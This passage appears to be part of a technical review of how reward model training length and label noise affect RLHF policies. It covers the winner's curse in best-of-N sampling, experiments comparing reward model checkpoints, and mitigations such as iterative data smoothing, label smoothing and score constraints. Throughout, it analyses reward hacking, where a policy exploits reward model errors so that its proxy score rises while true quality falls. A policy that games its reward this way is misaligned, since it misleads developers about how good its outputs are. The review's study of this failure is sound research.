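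An error in an answer's reward score affects the policy exactly as much as an equal difference in the answer's quality. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating an answer by 0.5 makes it 148 times as likely relative to an equally good answer with a correct score.

In best-of-N sampling, the selected answer tends to be overrated even if the reward model's errors average zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected error of the selected answer is

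$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from quality, and $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this formula for systems that keep the best-measured of several proposed changes, and it applies equally to answers.

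Here are two invented reward models. In both cases, the quality of the starting policy's answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model A makes an error on every answer, also with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model B scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the other one by 10 points. The table gives the average error and quality of the selected answer:

| N | Model A: error | Model A: quality | Model B: error | Model B: quality |
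|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 6.32 | 1.37 |

Model A ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and Model B ranks 99.9% correctly. Model B is better with up to 100 samples but much worse with 1,000, because the samples then usually include one of the rare answers it overrates, and that answer gets the highest score. Memorized labels could produce errors like Model B's, as with the unlucky comparison in the three-armed bandit.

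True quality can change direction more than once as optimization increases, so stopping at the first decline isn't always best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that quality changes direction at most once under best-of-N and similar methods, but the theorem as stated is too broad. Suppose quality is 0 for the lower-scoring half of answers, 1 for the next 49%, and 0 for the top 1%, except that it is 1 for the top 0.01%. The average quality under best-of-N is then 0.49 with one sample, 0.90 with 10, 0.06 with 500 and nearly 1 with 100,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises, which may be common in practice.

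Good test results don't rule out the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies the same problem in policies that assign people to treatments or places. In its simulation of matching refugees to cities, no assignment could beat a random one, but the usual method, which estimates the benefit with a fitted model, still reported employment gains of around 60%.

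They also proved that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the model is well calibrated and accurate on held-out data. This holds even when a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. One of their examples relies on regularization, which constrains a model to prevent overfitting and so biases its estimates where data are scarce. Early stopping is also a form of regularization, so by analogy, stopping at the right time can keep a reward model from memorizing bad labels but still leave errors that the policy can exploit.

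### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. A policy gradient method changes the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. If those answers all score nearly the same, the update is nearly zero, even if the tiny differences put them in perfect order.

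*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives its answers similar scores. Let $V$ be the variance of the reward model's scores across the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$, so if $V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound on training time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies with or without a KL penalty, and to true quality as well as the reward model's own score. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

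They also proved that training a policy can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model works because it scores one excellent answer far above the rest, so its mistakes about the others hardly matter. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. It covers only the time to reach a given gain, so an inaccurate reward model may still do harm later. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because even small differences in score are enough to pick the best answer.

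To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO. ArmoRM served as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They made another by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order. All the models' rewards were on a common scale:

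| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs of policy training, one of the trained reward models raised the gold score more than the gold model did. After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

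These correlations appear to come from only six reward models, so the 0.83 correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.98. Among the five trained models, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's own answers, which could explain part of their advantage. The squeezed gold model is stronger evidence that variance itself matters, because low variance is its only defect.

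High variance isn't enough by itself to raise the gold score. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match. In the main experiment, policies trained long enough against an imperfect reward model also leveled off sooner than those trained on the gold model, and their gold scores could fall.

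### Could longer reward model training speed up the policy?

Longer training widens margins, so it might give the policy a stronger signal. Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging larger margins during reward model training, although they did not test it. The argument for training longer has several steps, and only some have proofs:

1. Low variance slows policy gradient training. Razin and colleagues proved this under the assumptions above.
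2. Bradley-Terry training keeps widening the margins on pairs it can rank correctly. Soudry and colleagues' theorem proves this for linear models.
3. The widening extends to the policy's own answers. This is an inference. It should happen if the reward model is strengthening general features, such as clarity, but much less if it is memorizing individual pairs.
4. The wider margins make the policy learn faster. This is also an inference, and it probably requires uneven widening.

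Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change their results. They explain that the gradient is estimated from limited samples, so multiplying the rewards amplifies its noise as much as its signal. To help the policy, extra reward model training would have to separate answers that an earlier checkpoint scored almost alike, not just stretch differences that were already clear. The benefit should also be smaller with GRPO, which already stretches small differences.

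The same widening can make reward hacking start sooner. The update formula implies that with exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no KL penalty, tripling the scores makes the policy follow the same path three times as fast. If true quality would have peaked after 900 steps, it now peaks after 300, so a 600-step run ends after the peak instead of before it. Real runs use noisy gradients and usually Adam, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so the speed-up from uniform scaling should be much smaller. Uneven widening is harder to cancel, and it makes the policy learn the reward model's new distinctions sooner, whether they are correct or are mistakes from memorized labels.

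A developer can check for this by having several checkpoints score the same sample of the policy's answers, putting the scores on a common scale, and comparing their variance within each prompt and their accuracy against fresh labels for those answers. If variance and accuracy both rise in later checkpoints, the extra training is probably helping, but if variance rises while accuracy falls, the policy would get a stronger signal that is more often wrong.

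## Experiments that vary reward model training and measure the policy

The direct way to test overtraining is to train policies against several versions of one reward model that differ only in how long they were trained. A few experiments come close. In the largest, training the reward model for one, two or three epochs made little difference to PPO policies, although a third epoch seems to have hurt best-of-N sampling. In two others, the most accurate version of a reward model did not produce the best policy. Each experiment's results have other possible explanations, usually including chance.

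### The Accuracy Paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained policies against reward models saved at many points during training. The task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 questions for training, 500 for validation and 948 for testing. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The team built them on Longformer, a small language model designed for long texts, and used them to train T5 policies of three sizes with PPO. Three other reward models then judged the policies' answers:

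| Quality scored | Reward model training steps | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The researchers report that, for each task and policy size, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. They suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfit.

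That explanation is hard to reconcile with how they measured accuracy. They used test sets, so the most accurate reward model was the one that did best on unseen examples. That model may still have learned something that fails on the policy's own answers, but they don't report its accuracy on those.

They also plot policy quality as a surface over training steps and accuracy. Each checkpoint has only one accuracy, so the measured points for a task lie along a single curve rather than covering the surface. The experiment therefore can't separate an effect of high accuracy from an effect of long training.

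Chance could also produce the paradox, because the researchers picked the best runs from many and list only one random seed. Suppose they had compared ten checkpoints for each task and all ten gave equally good policies. The winner would be neither the least nor the most accurate checkpoint 80% of the time. If the nine comparisons (three tasks, three policy sizes) were independent, all nine winners would fall between those extremes about 13% of the time, or 39% with twenty checkpoints. The comparisons are probably not independent, since the three policies shared the same reward models, which makes a consistent pattern less surprising.

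A small difference between two policies could also easily reflect the judge's errors. Each judge was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model it was meant to check, and two of the three were wrong on about 30% of test examples.

Overoptimization is an unlikely cause because the KL coefficient was 0.3, 300 times the value Bai and colleagues used, and the average divergences in the plotted runs were around 5 at most. The team planned to interrupt training if the divergence passed 20, but the plotted runs appear to have stayed below that.

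Overconfidence can't explain the relevance and factuality results either, because those reward models gave fixed rewards (plus or minus 0.3 for relevance and plus or minus 0.5 for factuality) however confident they were. The completeness reward, however, depended on the size of the score. The settings list a single mean and standard deviation for normalizing that score. If the team applied these to every checkpoint, later checkpoints with more widely spread scores would have given larger rewards, which would have weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward.

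Another possible explanation is that the policy learned faster from the less accurate checkpoints. Razin and colleagues found that a policy can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores, and they got similar results with a smaller policy and with a different gold model. Chen and colleagues' measurements support this explanation only in part. For the smallest policy, the best reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness. For factuality, their paper describes the best model's rewards as less variable in one passage and more variable in a later one. These variances also appear to describe how rewards varied during training, while the theory concerns how rewards vary across different answers to the same prompt.

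The Accuracy Paradox is therefore weak evidence that a more accurate reward model harms the policy. But it adds to the evidence that the most accurate checkpoint is not necessarily the best one to train the policy against.

### Less data and more wrong labels

Khalaf and colleagues varied the training data and trained every proxy reward model for five epochs. They used the simulation of Coste and colleagues, with 44-million-parameter Pythia reward models as proxies and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold model. The proxies were trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and every setting was repeated with four random seeds. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

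The researchers define reward hacking as true reward that rises and then falls as optimization increases. It sometimes appeared even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with wrong labels and when the proxy had trained on less data. Both results are consistent with the theory that reward models do harm by fitting accidental patterns in a small or noisy sample.

The effect of dataset size isn't entirely clear. The researchers suggest that with a large dataset, the proxy's errors may show up early, so that true reward falls from the start. They don't count this as hacking, because their definition requires true reward to rise first. But such a reward model is worse than one that improves the answers up to $N = 50$ and then damages them, so less hacking doesn't always mean a better policy. The results appear only as curves, with no average across seeds to show whether it does here.

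Every proxy saw each pair five times, so proxies with more data also trained for longer. Five epochs come to 50,000 training examples with the smallest dataset and 400,000 with the largest, which means eight times as many updates at the same batch size.

The training pairs came from the same pool of prompts and answers that the proxies later scored. The pool has 1,000 prompts, so there were about 10 to 80 training pairs per prompt. The largest dataset could include at most 1.3% of the answers, so the proxies had not memorized most of the answers they scored. But they had been trained on the prompts, and hacking could be worse on new ones.

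In some runs with wrong labels, true reward fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly at large $N$. Khalaf and colleagues call this "reward grokking" and leave its cause to future work. This makes reward models harder to compare, because the ranking of two models at $N = 100$ may be reversed at $N = 10{,}000$.

### One, two or three epochs

Malik and colleagues trained PPO policies against 17 of the reward models from their RewardBench 2 project, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT and using a KL coefficient of 0.05. They scored each policy by its average on nine benchmark tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and training it with DPO on their institute's preference data raised the score to 60.3.

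They also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Here the RewardBench 2 score was a good predictor of the quality of the chosen answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

Although they did not set out to measure the effect of extra epochs on policies, their results contain four pairs of reward models that differ only in the listed number of epochs:

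| Starting model and data | Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 60.1 → 59.6 | 52.2 → 51.2 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 60.7 → 60.2 | 51.5 → 48.0 |
| Tulu RL, both datasets | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 59.9 → 59.8 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
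| Tulu SFT, Skywork data | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 49.2 → 50.0 |

(Tulu RL is a later version of the Tulu model. PPO and best-of-16 scores come from different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

Best-of-16 results moved in the same direction as the benchmark every time. They improved slightly with a second epoch and got worse in the two pairs that ended with a third epoch. The PPO score fell slightly in all four pairs, by 0.65 points on average.

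Two of the 17 reward models have identical listed settings, which gives a crude estimate of the noise. Their PPO scores were 59.5 and 60.3, and their best-of-16 scores were 53.6 and 53.0, so differences of 0.8 in PPO and 0.6 in best-of-16 can arise with no change in the recipe. By that estimate, the 3.5-point drop in best-of-16 is the only clear effect of extra epochs. PPO scores fell in all four comparisons, but that would happen by chance one time in sixteen if extra epochs had no effect.

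The reward model trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate had the lowest benchmark score in the epoch sweep and was clearly worse at picking answers, yet its PPO policy scored 60.2, about the same as the others. The single-epoch model at that learning rate, which also looked overtrained in the sweep, gave the highest PPO score of all 17.

One reason may be that the researchers reported the score of each reward model's best intermediate policy checkpoint over a variety of hyperparameters. Suppose one policy's scores during training were 58, 60, 59 and 55, and another's were 58, 60, 60 and 60. Both would be reported as 60, although only the first was overoptimized. A developer who trained the first policy to the end would end up with a policy that scores 55. The PPO scores therefore measure how good a policy can get if the developer has a reliable way to stop in time.

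A bad enough reward model does lower PPO scores. The team trained three reward models on deliberately flipped preferences, and the resulting policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The differences between epochs are tiny compared with the drop to 38.0.

They are also small compared with the effect of the reward model's starting point. Keeping the data, learning rate and number of epochs the same, Malik and colleagues replaced Tulu SFT with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

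| Reward model starts from | RewardBench 2 | PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama Instruct, first model | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct, second model | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |

The Llama-based reward models did better than the Tulu-based one on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but the PPO score was 4.6 to 5.9 points lower with them. That difference is most of the 6.3 points the policy gained with the Tulu-based reward model. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty. Tulu SFT and Llama Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training.

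The policy's training prompts also mattered. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data gave PPO scores of 57.0 and 58.5 when the policy trained on Tulu prompts. In this setup, a developer would gain more from matching the reward model to the policy and its prompts than from choosing between one epoch and three.

### A judge saved at seven points

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) comes closest to directly testing when to stop training a reward model. Its reward models are generative judges, which are language models that read two stories and answer A or B instead of scoring each story separately. Some judges reason in writing before they answer.

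The researchers began with pairs of stories from Reddit, each labeled to show which story had more votes. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to relabel about 22,000 other pairs and trained smaller judges on the new labels.

For the test, they trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with GRPO, rewarding it for correct verdicts, and saved it every 50 steps:

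| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Each saved judge then trained a policy with online DPO. The policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy learns to favor that kind of story. The gold judge compared stories from the resulting policies. The judge from step 250 produced a better policy than the more accurate judge from step 300.

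If the result is real, it is a case of overtraining without overfitting. Accuracy on held-out pairs was still rising at step 300. The judge can't have memorized repeated examples, because at 16 examples per step it had seen only about 4,800 of the roughly 43,700 available (each pair appears in both orders). Inflated margins can't be the cause either, because DPO received only the judge's choice between two stories, not a score. Raychev and colleagues offer the untested hypothesis that the judge learned reasoning that works on human-written stories but fails on the policy's.

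There is good reason to doubt the result, because the researchers give no ratings for the policies in this test, only a figure with fitted curves, and describe no repeated runs. Ratings in their main experiments were noisy. These used Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Between steps 450 and 460 of two policy runs, one policy's rating rose by 128 points and the other's fell by 76, which reversed their order.

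The policies in this test also trained on fewer prompts than in the main experiments, 40,000 instead of 90,000. At the stated batch size, that is about 210 steps. In the main runs, a policy of this size peaked around step 320 when trained against a reasoning judge. The test therefore probably ended before the point where a reward model's flaws harm the policy most.

One of those longer runs used a fully trained reasoning judge, and a parallel run used the same model without any judge training. The policy with the trained judge peaked at 803 Elo, and the other peaked at 542. By step 460, the first policy had fallen to 501, below the second, while its own judge's ratings kept rising. Judge training therefore helped if policy training stopped near the peak, but perhaps not if it stopped at step 460, although the ratings are too noisy to be sure which policy was really ahead by then.

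The gold judge may be the weakest part of the study. In the main experiments, judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate than reasoning judges, but the policies trained with them reached higher peaks in seven of eight comparisons, and the average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo. The gold judge also answers without reasoning and may have similar preferences. When the researchers had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the non-reasoning judge's policy in only 42. In one of the settings the gold judge favored, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. People might have ranked these policies, and the policies from steps 250 and 300, differently.

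### Changing only the labels

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run a cleaner experiment. The researchers retrained a reward model in eight ways to raise or lower the value it placed on certain kinds of formatting, such as headers, lists and closing summaries. All the versions used the same 5,997 pairs in the same order, with the same random seed, so only the labels differed.

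Retraining can change a reward model in unintended ways, so the researchers also trained a placebo reward model, using the original model's predicted probabilities as labels. They continued training six partly trained policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters, separately against each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. They compared each resulting policy with the one trained from the same starting point against the placebo. They fixed their predictions and most of their analysis before the first run.

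Their method for predicting the results could help a developer compare reward model checkpoints. Let $\Delta r$ be the new reward model's score for an answer minus the old one's, and $f$ any feature of the answer, such as its length. The predicted change in the average of $f$ is

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big],$$

where the covariance is across the current policy's answers to a prompt $x$, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the training setup. The policy should produce more of whatever the new model has started to score higher. For the main features, this explained 82% of the observed changes after 200 steps. (Two of the eight edits made answers grow so long that the researchers left them out, under a rule they had set beforehand.)

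If $f$ is true quality, the formula predicts whether changing the reward model will help. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a later checkpoint raises their scores by 0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The covariance between quality and score change is −0.05, so the later checkpoint should at first give a worse policy. A developer could calculate this from a few thousand answers with gold scores or human ratings, before training any policy. Nobody seems to have tried it on checkpoints from a single run.

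Over the first 30 steps of policy training, the predicted ranking of the edits closely matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for gold score and 0.94 for the gap between proxy and gold scores. By step 200, the ranking of the edits had reversed with both RLOO and GRPO, though the ranking of three real upgrades to the reward model had not. Developers who test checkpoints with short policy runs to save computation can therefore choose the wrong reward model.

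The studies differ in almost every respect:

| Study | What varied | Optimizer | Measure of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Training steps, 2 to 5,730 | PPO | Three reward models | Moderate accuracy gave the best policies |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 10,000 to 80,000 pairs; 0 or 25% wrong labels | Best-of-N | AlpacaRM | More hacking with wrong labels and with less data |
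| Malik and colleagues | 1 to 3 epochs | PPO | Nine benchmark tasks | 0.1 to 1.5 points lower with more epochs |
| Malik and colleagues | 1 to 3 epochs | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmark tasks | Up to 0.8 points higher with a second epoch, up to 3.5 lower with a third |
| Raychev and colleagues | Training steps, 0 to 300 | Online DPO | 32-billion-parameter judge | Step 250 beat the more accurate step 300 |
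| Wang and colleagues | Labels only | RLOO and GRPO | Two reward models | Ranking of edits reversed between steps 30 and 200 |

### What a clean test would need

No published experiment seems to have taken checkpoints of one Bradley-Terry reward model from before and after its lowest held-out loss and trained several policies against each. Experiments that look relevant also changed something else. In the SWE-RM work on coding agents, for example, the reward models that differed in calibration also had different training data.

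The checkpoints should come from a single run on human labels, since noise in those labels is the usual reason for expecting overfitting. Some should come from well after held-out loss reaches its minimum, because Raychev and colleagues stopped while accuracy was still rising. To keep the learning rate schedule from affecting the comparison, researchers could hold the rate constant, or briefly continue training from each saved point while lowering the rate to zero and use the resulting models as the checkpoints.

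Experimenters should then train policies against each checkpoint twice, once with its raw scores and once with its scores rescaled to a common spread. If a late checkpoint produces worse policies only with raw scores, the cause is its overconfidence. If it produces worse policies both ways, the extra training has damaged its rankings.

The number of policy runs matters most. The two reward models with identical settings in Malik and colleagues' results suggest that the standard deviation of a PPO score is about 0.6 points. Detecting a half-point difference at two standard errors would take about ten policies per checkpoint. Five checkpoints would need 50 runs with one version of the scores, close to the 54 that Wang and colleagues ran with a small policy. Some of the runs should use reward models trained with different random seeds, or the result might apply to only one reward model.

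The researchers should train all the policies well past their peaks and publish the whole curve. The peak shows what developers could gain by stopping at exactly the right point, and the end of the curve shows what they risk if they don't. Human judges or automatic checks should measure quality instead of a gold model.

A best-of-N version would take far less compute, since it needs no policy training. Coste and colleagues' simulation already includes 12,600 gold-scored answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Someone could train a 44-million-parameter reward model on some of the prompts, save it several times per epoch, and use each checkpoint to select from the same answers to the remaining prompts. Using the same answers for every checkpoint would also remove much of the noise that makes PPO comparisons compute-intensive.

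## Methods that reduce overfitting without stopping earlier

Developers can change a reward model's labels, loss or data so that extra training does less harm, instead of stopping training earlier. Several of these methods have improved reward models or policies in experiments. Most make the exact stopping point matter less, but none clearly removes the need to choose one.

### Labels that move during training

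Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing for the problem in their bandit example, where one unlucky comparison eventually puts a bad answer first. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Update the reward model on the current labels, as in ordinary training.
2. Move every label part of the way toward the model's own prediction.

Let $m_i$ be the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one in pair $i$, and $y_i$ the pair's label, which starts at 1. The second step is

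$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,y_i + \gamma\,\sigma(m_i),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how far the labels move. In their language model experiments, Zhu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.7$ and updated the labels once per epoch. If the model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance after the first epoch, the label drops from 1 to 0.72. If the prediction is still 60% after the second epoch, the label drops to about 0.64.

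Whether the model learns a comparison depends on whether the margin or the label moves faster. If the dataset compares the same two answers a thousand times, the gradients add up and the margin reaches the right value while the labels have hardly changed. If the dataset compares them only once, the margin moves a thousand times more slowly, but the label softens just as fast. The label then reaches the model's prediction before the model has learned much from it, and the comparison stops having any effect. If the model started out indifferent between the two answers, it stays close to indifferent.

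In the unlucky version of the bandit, with the same learning rate as before and $\gamma = 0.01$, arm 1's lead over arm 3 settles at 0.40 and its lead over arm 2 at 0.98 (both should be 1). Further training doesn't change either lead, so arm 1, the best arm, stays first.

In a table of scores that start at zero, we can work out where training ends. Each gradient step moves the scores in proportion to the gaps between labels and predictions, and each label step closes part of the same gaps. For small steps, the final scores therefore minimize

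$$\mathcal{L}(r) + \frac{\gamma}{2\eta}\sum_a r(a)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the original labels and $\eta$ the learning rate. The second term is a standard penalty on large scores. In this simple case, the developer no longer has to choose a stopping time but has to choose the ratio $\gamma/\eta$ instead. If the ratio is too low, the model learns the unlucky comparison after all, and if it is too high, the model learns very little.

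Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that training for long enough would erase everything the model had learned. Their Theorem 3.3 states that the process has only one resting point, where every margin is zero and every label is 1/2. But the equations behind the theorem don't match the printed algorithm. In the equations, the labels of comparisons that an answer won move toward the model's prediction, while the labels of comparisons it lost move toward the opposite prediction. In the algorithm, both move toward the model's prediction, so training can come to rest wherever labels and predictions agree.

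Another version keeps the labels fixed and gives less weight to pairs the model is unsure about. In theory, training would stay at the true rewards once it reached them, but in preliminary experiments this version overfit and did worse than the original.

### Overoptimization after stopping at the lowest loss

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to relabel pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the reward models began to overfit after one to two epochs, but with iterative data smoothing, held-out loss kept falling until training converged.

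They then took each method's checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss and used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against it. The policy trained against the ordinary reward model was overoptimized within a few thousand steps. With the smoothed reward model, the gold score kept rising.

The ordinary reward model had already been stopped at its lowest held-out loss, but this did not prevent overoptimization. As in the bandit, the harmful errors may have been too rare to show in that loss.

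Results on a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, support the same point. Ordinary training barely lowered test accuracy on this dataset, and the two methods had similar loss and accuracy, but the resulting policies still differed significantly in gold score.

Part of the difference could come from the size of the scores. Softer labels produce smaller margins, which can make a policy change more slowly and peak later. Zhu and colleagues describe the results by training step, but comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would help separate this effect from improved rankings. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the penalty did little to restrain either policy.

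The simulation also suits iterative data smoothing, because the gold model that produced the labels also scored the policies. The label errors were therefore random, which is the kind of error the method is meant to correct. The method would not correct systematic bias in human labels, because the reward model would learn to predict that bias.

Even with smoothing, Zhu and colleagues found that restoring the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch helped, because bad labels in one epoch could damage the model. They also chose the final reward model by validation loss. The method therefore makes the exact stopping point matter less, but still relies on held-out pairs to choose it.

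### Softening every label by the same amount

Label smoothing is simpler, because the labels don't change during training. The developer picks a small number $\epsilon$ and treats every label as if it had that chance of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest at a margin of $\log[(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon]$, which is 2.2 when $\epsilon = 0.1$. A larger margin raises the loss, so the margin no longer grows without limit.

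With label smoothing, a wrong label still moves the scores in the wrong direction. In the bandit with $\epsilon = 0.1$, full training puts arm 3 ahead of arm 1 by 2.2 points instead of infinitely far, and a policy that picks the highest score still chooses the worst answer. Smoothing also lowers arm 1's lead over arm 2 from 1.00 to 0.78. It softens the labels of all comparisons equally, whereas iterative data smoothing softens those of poorly supported comparisons before the model can learn them.

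The most direct evidence about stopping comes from *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which describes music reward models trained first on machine-made labels and then on human ones. Without smoothing, loss on real data rose substantially during the first stage while accuracy changed much less, as usually happens when a model grows overconfident. With smoothing, accuracy stayed within about a point of 75.3% from step 2,000 to step 20,000. After the second stage, the smoothed model scored 77.8% on musical quality and 74.0% on how well the music matched the request, compared with 75.2% and 71.0% without smoothing.

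Stopping almost anywhere in that range would therefore have given similar accuracy, but the researchers stopped after 1.5 epochs to avoid overfitting to specific patterns in the data.

Smoothing may help most where preferences look strongest. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and averaged their margins for each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the largest average margins. Its training loss quickly fell to almost zero while its validation loss rose. Smoothing the labels kept the training loss from approaching zero and improved performance significantly. This fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models memorize strong preferences more than weak ones.

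The same ten models can also help find wrong labels. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average margin was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. On the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average margins, GPT-4's choice matched the original label only 16% of the time. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on the fifth of the training pairs with the lowest average margins and trained reward models on those pairs alone, validation performance improved. However, some of these labels may record a real minority preference, which flipping would erase.

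Other results are mixed. *GRAM* (2025), which trains a language model to name the better of two answers, reports that smoothing was critical for its reward model, although earlier work had found that it did little for language models. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated robots, smoothing helped only slightly, even when some labels were deliberately wrong.

Label smoothing reduces how much the stopping point affects the reward model's confidence, and sometimes its accuracy. If the only problem is uniform overconfidence, temperature scaling can correct it after training.

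### A constraint on the average score

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the part of the network that makes margins grow. The score is the product of the scoring head's weights $w$ and the network's hidden state $h$, and can be written as

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi,$$

where $\|w\|$ and $\|h\|$ are the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors and $\psi$ is the angle between them. The norm of $w$ began near 1 and stayed there during training. Wider margins therefore had to come from the hidden states. Over one epoch, the hidden states of the two answers in a pair moved steadily apart, and the distance became much larger for some pairs than for others.

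The researchers argue that this growing variation in hidden-state norms is the main reason reward models generalize badly. (They call the problem over-optimization, but they mean that accuracy improves on familiar kinds of answers and stalls or falls on unfamiliar ones.) To control it, they add a term to the loss for each batch $B$ of pairs:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) + r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

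This term pulls the average score in the batch toward zero, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss alone leaves it undetermined.

The constraint does not limit the margins directly. If every chosen answer scores 10 and every rejected answer scores −10, the average score and the penalty are both zero. Hong and colleagues state that the penalty restrains each answer in proportion to its own score. That would follow if it penalized the square of every score, but it penalizes the square of their average. The constraint discourages one prompt's answers from all scoring far above or below another's, though the pressure on any one pair is weak because a batch contains 128 pairs. The constraint resembles the term that Eisenstein and colleagues used to put the members of an ensemble on the same scale.

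The measured benefits are modest but fairly consistent. Hong and colleagues trained four small reward models on 51,200 pairs labeled by ArmoRM and tested them on new prompts answered by language models that had not written any of the training answers. They measured agreement with ArmoRM's rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation:

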